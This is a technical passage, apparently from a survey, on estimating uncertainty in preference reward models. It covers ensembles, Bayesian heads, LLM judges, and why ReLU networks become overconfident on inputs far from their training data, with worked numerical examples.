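Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so each member of an ensemble can have its own zero point. Suppose three members score an answer 1, 6 and −4, and score its rival 0, 5 and −5. All three score the answer exactly one point higher, but the standard deviation of its scores is 5. That spread comes from the different zero points, so treating it as disagreement would wrongly flag the answer as uncertain.

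Subtracting each member's overall average removes only part of the problem. Both answers in a training pair usually respond to the same prompt, so a member's scores can shift by a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty, proportional to $\big(r_k(\text{chosen}) + r_k(\text{rejected})\big)^2$, that pulls the midpoint of every training pair towards zero, a step it calls crucial and often overlooked. Another remedy is to measure the spread of the difference between two answers' scores, because the constants cancel in that difference.

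### Five members and two options

Take five members whose scores share a common zero point, and two answers to the same prompt.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| Option B | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.45 |

For A, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.02. Dividing by $K - 1 = 4$ gives a variance of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.07. For B, the squared deviations are 2.25, 2.25, 6.25, 12.25 and 1, which add up to 24, so the variance is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.45.

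B has the higher mean. With $\beta = 1$, however, the lower confidence bound is 2.0 − 0.07 = 1.93 for A and 2.5 − 2.45 = 0.05 for B, so A is preferred. With $\beta = 2$, the bounds are 1.86 for A and −2.40 for B. A is preferred whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.21, so even a mild penalty for uncertainty is enough to change the choice from B to A.

The members' scores can also be turned into choice probabilities. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the five members give probabilities of 88%, 25%, 96%, 5% and 82% that a person would choose B over A, with an average $\bar p$ of 59%. The variance of that choice splits into two parts:

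$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k), \qquad 0.242 = 0.136 + 0.106.$$

Of the total uncertainty of 0.242, 0.136 comes from the members' disagreement and is epistemic. The other 0.106 is the randomness that remains inside each member's prediction and is aleatoric. If all five members had predicted 59%, the total would still be 0.242, but all of it would be aleatoric. A 59% prediction from a single model therefore can't show whether people are nearly evenly split or the model is guessing.

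Choosing A may still be a mistake, since B's true value could be 4. Caution helps only if the uncertainty estimates are roughly right. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated choice among three options, where the worst option has the highest and least certain estimate. A rule that ignores uncertainty has a 39% chance of doing worse than picking at random, compared with 0.15% for a rule that accounts for it. However, the cautious rule in the simulation uses the true variance of every estimate, whereas real reward models have to estimate that variance.

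### Estimates that measure disagreement among people

Some reward models have a head that outputs two numbers for each option, a mean score and a variance. The variance takes little extra computation, but it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The model treats an option's value as varying randomly around its mean each time someone judges it, and training fits the variance to the noise in human choices. If two answers have mean scores 2 points apart, the ordinary formula predicts that 88% of people choose the higher one. If each score also has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction drops to about 73%.

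The variance is an output of the same network as the score, so on an unfamiliar option it can be as much of a guess. *RewardUQ* leaves variance heads out of its comparison. It argues that the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for the noise in people's choices, so the score is a fixed but unknown number and all uncertainty about it is epistemic.

An ensemble's spread can also measure human disagreement if its members are trained to reflect it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train ensembles so that the weighted share of members preferring an answer should match the share of people who prefer it. They add members one at a time, training each on the remaining gap between the ensemble's split and the human vote. On four datasets with several votes per comparison, ensembles of two to four members matched the votes better than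 any single model that always picks a definite winner could.

When such an ensemble splits evenly, it predicts that people are split, and that prediction may be well founded. If the members were all trained to learn the same preferences, an even split instead suggests that the data did not determine the answer. The spread is calculated the same way in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing how the members were trained.

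### Is disagreement higher where the error is larger?

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this with models that predict which of two summaries people prefer. The main training set held 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Every ensemble member started as a copy of the same small language model (between 117 million and 1.3 billion weights) with a new random final layer. Each member was then trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice.

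The ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. This result is weaker than it seems because people's choices on this task are noisy, and the models agreed with the human labels only about 61% to 65% of the time. A model can be well calibrated on such data just by giving modest probabilities to most pairs.

Gleave and Irving then used the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to have labelled. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and asked for the human label of the one that looked most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. One strategy picked the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most, another picked the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, and a third used the scores of one randomly chosen member. Over five training runs, none of the strategies did significantly better than choosing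 at random.

The strategies might have failed even with good uncertainty estimates, for example because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the estimates themselves, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset, generated new labels from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data. They now knew the true probability for each pair, so they could compare the ensemble's error in predicting it with the disagreement among its members.

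The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by disagreement also ranked them by error. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that flagging the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement caught about a quarter of the worst 10% of errors and missed the rest, while random flags would catch a tenth.

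Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model, though doing so reduces the number of labels needed. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, and they extrapolate that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough. They didn't test either idea, and they studied only summaries.

Christiano and colleagues got better results in 2017 with a similar method of choosing questions. According to Gleave and Irving, it used labels more efficiently in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks. The members of those ensembles did not start from a shared language model, which fits the explanation that shared pretraining is to blame. But the tasks and data also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

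### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* tests small heads, low-rank adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head on much larger models. It starts with general-purpose Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and versions of up to 8 billion weights already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It trains each method on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tests it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Adapters and dropout ran only on models with up to 4 billion weights because they need more compute.

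The ranking score rewards a method for being confident when it is right and penalises it for being confident when it is wrong:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}.$$

$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are how many of each the model was confident about. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 pairs right. If it is confident about 40 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, the score is 40/76 − 5/44 = 0.41. If it is confident about everything, the score is 0.24, and if it is never confident, the score is 0.

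The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but trailed the small heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the small heads, which work on a frozen hidden state, did much better when the starting model had already been trained on preferences. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the whole network.

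The score improved by less and less as models got larger. Confident correct answers increased with size faster than confident mistakes decreased. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns to overconfidence in larger models. Its calibration diagrams, which compare a 0.6-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter model, complicate this explanation, because the smaller model tended to be slightly overconfident in its firm predictions.

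Calibration errors were mostly below 10% for the predicted probabilities and below 4% for the ends of the intervals. The interval error counts only cases where the true frequency falls outside the interval, so an interval from 0% to 100% would have no error. A low interval error therefore shows that the intervals are rarely too narrow on average, but they could still be too wide to be useful. The one exception was the small heads trained on the general-purpose model with 32 billion weights, whose interval error was much higher.

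To test how much supposedly identical reward models differ, Banerjee and colleagues trained a Gemma-2B reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze it, and trained ten linear heads on its hidden state with the same data and settings. On each of four RewardBench test sets, the ten scores for the preferred answer had a median variance above 3.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores also varied widely between heads, so the heads can't differ only by a constant offset.

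The ten heads share everything except their last layer, although the paper describes their spread as disagreement between independently trained models. A linear layer trained on fixed inputs usually has one best solution, which all ten heads would approach with enough training. They trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread probably comes from unfinished training. A large spread also doesn't show by itself that the heads disagree most on the answers they get wrong.

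### Language models as judges

Many developers don't train a reward model and instead ask a general-purpose language model which answer is better. They can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one, reading the probability it assigns to its verdict, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the verdict changes.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges tend to be more confident than they are accurate, and proposed having another model read several judges' critiques and decide. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, this raised accuracy by as much as 47% and cut calibration error by as much as 54%. The result depended heavily on which model made the final decision. When it departed from the judges' majority vote, a large Qwen3 model was right 34 times and wrong 12 times, while GPT-4o was right 6 times and wrong 112 times.

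A simple way to use an LLM judge's confidence is to accept only verdicts with at least 90% confidence when the goal is 90% agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tried this rule with GPT-4 and reports problems on Chatbot Arena votes and Reddit summaries, because the rule assumes that the judge's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Methods that set the threshold using 500 examples with known human verdicts did better when a separately trained estimator supplied the confidence. It is less clear whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence did not test this.

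Moral questions may have no agreed right answer, so researchers often check whether models are unsure where people are divided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models dilemmas about who should receive a donated kidney. In clear cases, they often chose what most people chose. In contested cases, where people were divided, the models tended to give the same recommendation every time. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but not reliably in the right cases. As the paper notes, some critics consider it unfair to compare repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. One person asked the same question many times might not vary much either.

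*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the probability that models gave each choice with the share of people who made it. Larger models picked the majority's choice more often, with agreement peaking at 0.65 for GPT-4o mini, but higher agreement did not guarantee that the models' probabilities matched the human shares.

Sampling a model's verdict on the same question many times helps predict whether the verdict is stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to judge 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. Cases where a model's verdicts varied more across repeated judgments were more likely to get a different verdict after an alteration. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. This measures instability rather than error, since a model can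 give the same wrong verdict to every version of a case.

High confidence doesn't make a moral verdict stable either. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) pressured models with tactics such as citing an authority or a majority opinion. For answers first given with over 90% confidence, its measure of vulnerability was 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. The analysis is exploratory and covers seven of the study's nine models, and its result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.078).

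The most direct comparisons of models' stated confidence with human disagreement use subjective questions other than moral ones. Lu and colleagues asked two models with 8 billion weights to label texts and state their confidence, then converted the answers into probabilities and compared them with the share of annotators who chose each label. Without further training, the correlation was 0.20 to 0.34 for sarcasm, 0.50 to 0.58 for offensiveness, and 0.60 to 0.66 for positive or negative sentiment. These figures make the confidence itself look better than it is, because they also rise when a model picks the majority's label. Even a model that was always 100% confident could get a positive correlation.

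Training on the full distribution of votes raised the correlation for sarcasm from 0.34 to 0.70 in one model. When Lu and colleagues trained the same model on offensiveness and tested it on sarcasm, the correlation was 0.35, almost the same as with no training. The average gap between the model's probabilities and the human vote shares still shrank, from 0.42 to 0.26. Most of what the model learned about when people disagree was therefore specific to its training task.

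Banerjee and colleagues asked language models directly for the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text for its aesthetic value, with a wider range where people are likely to disagree. They took the midpoint of each range as the true score, so the experiment can't show whether the ranges match the scores real people would give.

### Options without a human verdict

Researchers can only test whether a value model's uncertainty tracks its error if they know the error, which requires human judgments. All of these tests therefore use options that people have judged, or similar ones. *RewardUQ* also used labelled pairs to choose each method's settings. People had also compared the most unfamiliar texts in Gleave and Irving's study, which were summaries of news articles.

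Gleave and Irving's oracle can label pairs that no person has seen, but it learned from the same kind of comparisons as the ensembles it tests, so its labels would also be guesses on text unlike any in those comparisons.

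## What happens to uncertainty estimates far from the training data?

The structure of a neural network constrains a value model's score and uncertainty even for options that nobody has judged. For one common type of network, a short proof shows how the model behaves very far from the training data. The proof only covers inputs that grow without limit, and most unfamiliar options are unfamiliar in some other way, so experiments matter too.

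### Why confidence grows with distance

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus an offset, $z$, and output $\max(0, z)$. A unit is switched on when $z > 0$. As long as the same units stay on, each unit either passes on its $z$ or outputs 0, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. $V$ and $a$ can change only when some unit switches on or off, and these switching points divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat edges.

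Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that such classifiers almost always become certain far from their data:

1. Take an input $x$ and scale it up, so that the position is $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ increasing. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves a region never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves.
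2. From there on, the output for class $k$ is $\alpha\,(V_k \cdot x) + a_k$, a straight line in $\alpha$.
3. The gap between two classes is $\alpha\,(V_k - V_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$. It grows without limit unless the two slopes are equal.
4. The softmax function turns outputs into probabilities by $e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V$. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate this condition unless its output is constant. Their result holds for "almost any" input rather than every input because a few directions lead to exact ties.

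The theorem is about classifiers, but it extends easily to a value model built from ReLU units. Far along the path, an option's score is $\alpha s + c$ for some slope $s$. As $\alpha$ grows, the Bradley-Terry probability that this option is preferred to a fixed, familiar one tends to 1 if $s$ is positive and to 0 if $s$ is negative.

Suppose the family's summer ratings had included indoor temperatures from 22 to 28 °C, and the family preferred cooler flats. A network with two hidden units might learn these log-odds of approval:

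$$f(T) = 0.5\max(0,\, 26 - T) - \max(0,\, T - 26).$$

The network predicts sensible approval probabilities of 12% at 28 °C, 73% at 24 °C and 88% at 22 °C. But for an unheated January flat at 4 °C, it predicts log-odds of 11, or a probability of 99.998%. No rating supports that figure, which comes from extending the line the network fitted between 22 and 26 °C.

The usual calibration correction divides the outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 would lower the probability at 4 °C to 99.6%, but a flat at −18 °C would get 99.998%. Hein and colleagues point out that neither this correction nor a "reject" option in the classifier can identify inputs far from the training data.

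A radial basis function network behaves differently. It adds up bumps, each centred on a training example and fading with distance. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal outputs and nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove a bound on the distance needed for this. With two classes, a fading rate of 1 and a total weight difference of 10, their formula puts the confidence within one percentage point of 50% at a distance of 2.5 from the nearest example. They describe getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

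### An ensemble on the same path

Far enough along any fixed direction, each member of an ensemble of ReLU scorers gives a score that is linear in distance. At a large distance $t$ the constant term is negligible, so member $k$ gives a score of about $s_k t$, where $s_k$ is its slope. The mean and standard deviation of the scores both grow in proportion to $t$, so their ratio approaches a constant.

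If five members have slopes 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, their mean score is $4t$ and their standard deviation is $t$, so the lower confidence bound at two standard deviations is $2t$. In the earlier five-member example, option A, on which nearly all the members agreed, had a lower bound of 1.86. The far option overtakes it at $t = 0.93$, and its bound reaches 20 at $t = 10$ and 2,000 at $t = 1{,}000$. A rule designed to avoid uncertain options would therefore pick the most distant one available.

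In general the bound is $(\bar s - \beta\,\sigma_s)\,t$, where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the slopes. Setting $\beta$ to 5 would make the bound fall in this direction, but directions in which the slopes agree more closely would need a larger $\beta$. A large $\beta$ also penalises well-supported options.

The slopes can agree by chance. If they are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the members' extrapolations contain no information. Even then, with $\beta = 2$, the lower bound rises without limit in about one direction in 180 for five members and one in 27 for three.

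The ensemble's raw standard deviation grows with $t$, so a fixed threshold on it would catch the far option. The lower confidence bound fails because the score grows just as fast. Disagreement about the sign of the slope also shows up in the average predicted probability that a person prefers the far option. If three members' scores rise and two fall, that probability settles at 60%.

A Bayesian linear head has the same problem when its hidden state can grow. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons of each kind, the option (1,1,0) had an uncertainty of 0.10. If reported happiness and wellbeing each have a weight of one half, that option has a score of 1, and the option (100,100,0) has a score of 100, an uncertainty of 10 and a lower bound of 80, although no comparison involved a difference of more than one unit.

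### A Bayesian repair and its limit

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the network's fixed weights with a bell-shaped distribution around them. The prediction is then an average over all the weights that the distribution allows. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person would prefer a far option to a familiar one, a standard formula called the probit approximation gives

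$$p \approx \sigma(z), \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v}},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the log-odds and $v$ their variance. When $v$ is zero, this is the ordinary formula. A larger variance pulls the probability towards 50% but never past it, so the verdict stays the same and only the confidence changes.

With $m = 4t$ and $v = t^2$, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow in proportion to $t$. As $t$ increases, $z$ tends to $4/\sqrt{\pi/8} = 6.38$, and the confidence levels off at 99.8%. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit is always below 1, and that a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to ensure this.

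However, a confidence of 99.8% gives no sign that the model is guessing. More data like the training data can raise it further. If the added data cut the standard deviation in this direction to a tenth, the limit of $z$ becomes 63.8, and the confidence differs from 1 by about $10^{-28}$. A wider prior lowers the confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also makes the network underconfident near that data.

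The same group traced the problem to its cause and proposed a remedy in a second paper, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The mean grows linearly with distance and the variance quadratically, so the standard deviation can only keep pace with the mean. Their remedy is to add infinitely many further ReLU units whose switching points lie at regular intervals from the data outwards. Each has a random weight with an average of zero. A unit that switches on at distance $c$ contributes a variance proportional to $(t-c)^2$ at distance $t$, and adding up all the units passed so far gives

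$$\int_0^t (t-c)^2\,dc = \frac{t^3}{3}.$$

With the extra units, the variance grows cubically with distance from the data and eventually outpaces the mean. The units leave the average prediction unchanged and add almost no variance near the data, so engineers can attach them to a network after training. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, far from the data, the predicted probabilities approach an even split across the classes, including when there are more than two.

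The table continues the example and assumes that the extra units add a variance of $t^3$.

| Distance $t$ | Fixed weights | Bell-shaped distribution over weights | With infinitely many extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 87.2% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 55.0% |

The lower confidence bound is now also sensible. At two standard deviations, it falls from 1.2 at $t = 1$ to 0 at $t = 3$ and −26 at $t = 10$.

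This repair mainly concerns extreme distances. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, describe its performance on unfamiliar inputs nearer the data as more of an afterthought. They add a "none of these" output to the classifier and compute it from the squares of the last hidden values. Squares outgrow the linear outputs of the ordinary classes, so this output is the largest far from the data. They train it on examples from outside the task so that it also detects nearer cases. Training on such examples isn't enough by itself. In a toy problem, a classifier that had learned to give them low confidence was less confident just outside its data but highly confident again further out.

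### Measurements outside the training range

Experiments usually test much smaller distances from the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used a large benchmark to compare the accuracy and calibration of many methods as test data shift away from the training data. Later authors cite it in favour of ensembles. Kirsch (2024), for example, credits it in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* with showing that ensembles beat more complex Bayesian approximations on many tasks. This result only ranks the methods against each other, and the best one may still be far too confident.

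Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, trained networks on a task where they knew the right answer, estimating the strength of gravity from simulated measurements of a pendulum's mass, length and maximum angle, and ten noisy timings of its swing. The 90,000 training pendulums were 0.2 to 0.8 metres long, with gravity between 5 and 15 m/s². Caldeira and Nord compared an ensemble of ten networks, a Bayesian network with a distribution over all its weights, and concrete dropout, a form of test-time dropout that learns during training how many units to switch off.

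The first test used longer pendulums while keeping gravity within the training range. The measure of miscalibration was the area between the actual and ideal calibration curves, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

| Length of the test pendulums | Ensemble | Bayesian network | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 m (as in training) | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 m | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
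| 1.2 to 1.6 m | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.21 |

Concrete dropout had the best calibration on familiar pendulum lengths and by far the worst on unfamiliar ones. Because the training task was easy, it had learned to switch off fewer than one unit in 10,000, so the disagreement between repeated passes was close to zero almost everywhere. The ensemble did best on unfamiliar lengths, although it too was overconfident on the longest pendulums.

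All three methods did worse when the right answer lay outside the training range. For gravity above 15 m/s², they returned values near the top of the training range and never above it, though nothing in the network's design enforced that limit. The uncertainty estimates from the ensemble and the Bayesian network rose, but much more slowly than their errors. A value model that failed in the same way would underrate options much better than any in its training data, and its uncertainty estimates would be too low to reflect the error.

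These networks didn't extrapolate along a line as the theorem describes, and there was no reason to expect them to, because their inputs were unfamiliar but not large. The inputs were timings, which shrink under stronger gravity because the pendulum swings faster. A half-metre pendulum takes 1.4 seconds per swing at 10 m/s² and 1.0 second at 20 m/s².

### Does disagreement vanish in larger models?

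Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that ensembles of large networks disagreed less than ensembles of small ones. This is surprising because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and separate networks with test-time dropout, on images of handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, varying both network size and the amount of training data.

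On the digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew, even with the same training data. On the photographs, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers expected it to peak. They called this region the hole. Accuracy did not drop there, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

They then tested whether epistemic uncertainty could separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For networks trained on the photographs and tested on pictures of house numbers, the AUC fell below 0.5 for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data, so uncertainty tended to be lower for the unfamiliar images. Detection worked well for large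 networks with plenty of data. It also mostly worked for networks trained on the digits and tested on pictures of clothing.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts as if it contained an ensemble. Averaging over $M$ independent members divides the variance by $M$, so two averages of many members agree more closely than two single members. For example, single scorers that differ by a standard deviation of 2.45, like the five members' scores for option B, would differ by only 0.245 after averaging in groups of 100. The single scorers still disagree as much, but comparing the group averages no longer shows how much.

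To demonstrate this, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other and slowly got worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch also split a single wide network into ten smaller ones by selecting different subsets of its weights. Together they recovered much of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits the explanation but does not prove it. The smaller networks were also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's own confidence was.

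*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) attributes the collapse of ensemble disagreement to training itself. It proves that, under its assumptions, the expected disagreement of an ensemble of any size tends to zero as training continues, while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. It also analyses a linear case where disagreement persists but depends on a setting of the training procedure.

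The earlier example with three features shows how that can happen, because its training options don't determine the difference between the weights on reported happiness and wellbeing. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights only in directions that change the model's predictions on the training data, so each ensemble member keeps the difference it started with. The members' scores for the ambiguous option (1,0,1) have a standard deviation of 0.71 if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.007 if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, even though the data and the ambiguity are the same. Disagreement can equal the Bayesian uncertainty here only if engineers draw the starting weights from the prior, and in practice they usually choose them to make training work well.

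These results come from image classifiers and theory. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for large language models. It measures how much an ensemble's members disagree about the next piece of text, using the average divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's pooled one. In the public model families studied, disagreement declined steadily with model size rather than collapsing. It fell as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.20, so ten times as many weights reduced it by 24% to 37%.

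Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that the remaining error of the pooled prediction fell faster, with exponents of 0.24 to 0.33 in the public families, so ensembles of larger models captured a larger share of their members' error. This finding depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is for any model, and with some plausible estimates the growth is small. They name this as their most important limitation. They also found more disagreement on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on general web text.

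How ensemble members come to differ matters more than how large they are. Most ensembles of reward models start from one pretrained model, which reduces their disagreement. To measure this effect, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models that shared the first 1, 5, 25 or 125 of 200 units of training and then continued separately. The formula they fitted to the results predicts that about 37% of the disagreement from fully separate training remains when members share the first half of their training, and about 30% when they share the first 125 units and then train all their weights separately. When only small low-rank adapters differed after the first 125 units, the disagreement was another two to four times smaller, or roughly 8% to 15% of the full amount.

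Whether smaller disagreement is a problem depends on how engineers use it. Disagreement can still flag unfamiliar options as long as it is higher on them than on familiar ones. Kirsch found that this ranking on the digits got slightly better in wider networks, although disagreement shrank on all the images. For a lower confidence bound, the size of the disagreement also has to be right. If members disagree by a tenth of what they should, a bound set at two standard deviations gives only the protection that 0.2 standard deviations would give with the correct disagreement.

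### Falling back to a constant

In experiments by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023), predictions often became more cautious as inputs became less familiar. They moved towards a single value, close to the best guess from the training labels alone. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of ten classes drifted towards 10% for each class.

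Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a small model to distinguish the training data from the test data. The more easily it could do so, the more unfamiliar the test data were. Across eight datasets (seven of images and one of text) and three training objectives, predictions moved closer to the constant as the data became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift toward a constant prediction to the size of the hidden values. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to the limited set of directions that familiar inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs partly miss these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the fixed offsets in each layer, which the researchers found together produce something close to the best constant guess. The effect failed in some cases, including on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately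 altered to mislead the network.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues and the findings of Kang and colleagues concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Scaling up an input makes its signal larger, and a ReLU network carries that signal through to its output. A photograph turned into a sketch, or a digit rotated on its side, has an unfamiliar pattern but no greater magnitude than the training images, and its signal fades in the network. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited magnitude, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

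If a value model falls back to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, the consequences depend on the constant. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each answer to a classification question, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant guess for any single class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while abstaining has a value of 0. A network that falls back to these constants therefore abstains on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues chose the rewards so that the fallback would be this cautious decision.

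The fallback is less helpful for a reward model trained on comparisons. Without information about the options, its best prediction is an even split, which means giving both the same score. An unfamiliar option would then get a middling score, which is much safer than a score that rises with distance from the training data. But a terrible unfamiliar option would get the same score, so the score alone wouldn't distinguish it from a familiar, mediocre one.

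Ensemble disagreement could also be lowest on the least familiar options, if every member falls back to the same constant there. Suppose all the members give an unfamiliar option a score of 0, and their scores for a familiar one average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. At two standard deviations below the mean, the familiar option's lower bound is −0.3 and the unfamiliar option's is 0, so the cautious rule picks the unfamiliar one. This might explain some of the cases in which Fellaji and Pennerath found less disagreement on unfamiliar images, but they did not test it. A network that predicts its own variance can do better, because its fallback includes a large variance. Kang and colleagues found that the predicted variance rose as inputs became less familiar.

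### What carries over to language models

Text can't be scaled up by a factor of a thousand, because a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a fixed list of numbers. With a limited vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite, so the score has a maximum. Hein and colleagues note a similar restriction for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, and say their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images.

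Language models also normalise their internal values, commonly with layer normalisation. This subtracts the average of a list of hidden values and divides by their standard deviation, so the result has the same size however large the input was. Rashid and colleagues show that a network with this step can't become arbitrarily confident far from its data, because everything computed afterwards stays within limits. They find no such guarantee for batch normalisation, which uses averages from the training data.

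These limits can be very loose. If a reward model's final hidden state has 4,096 values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its length is always 64. If the last layer's weights have a length of 0.1, two options' scores can differ by at most 12.8 points, which still allows a predicted preference of 99.9997%.

Normalisation also changes what a Bayesian linear head can detect. Since every hidden state has about the same length, uncertainty can be high only when the hidden state points in a direction the training pairs didn't cover. The remedy of adding infinitely many units loses its guarantee, because that guarantee relies on variance growing at distances the normalised hidden states can't reach.

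The final layer is still linear, so an ensemble of linear heads can still overshoot within the limits. Suppose the training answers reached at most 3 along some direction in the hidden state, and the heads' slopes in that direction average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If the lower bound is the mean minus two standard deviations, this direction adds at most 6 to the lower bound for a training answer, but 24 for an answer that reaches 12. An answer could reach 12 by having much more of a feature that raised scores in training, such as a step-by-step layout, than any answer a person judged.

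There is less evidence that signals fade and disagreement shrinks in reward models. The only text dataset in Kang and colleagues' study was Amazon reviews, and the model was DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied much larger models, but those predicted the next piece of text and did not score answers by human preference. They found higher disagreement on specialised text, which is encouraging for using disagreement as a flag. But the chess games and chemical formulas they tested differ obviously from ordinary web text, while an answer can look like ordinary prose and still be unlike anything people have judged.

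## Does an unfamiliar input mean an unreliable verdict?

An ensemble's disagreement can stay low far from the training data, so engineers also use out-of-distribution detectors to measure unfamiliarity directly. These detectors don't rely on the network's own uncertainty estimate, which is arbitrary where there are no training data, as Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) note in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*. But a detector can miss unfamiliar options, and the value model can still score an unfamiliar option correctly.

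### Distance between features

The most common detectors of this kind use the hidden state. Plain distance is a poor measure there because some features vary more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

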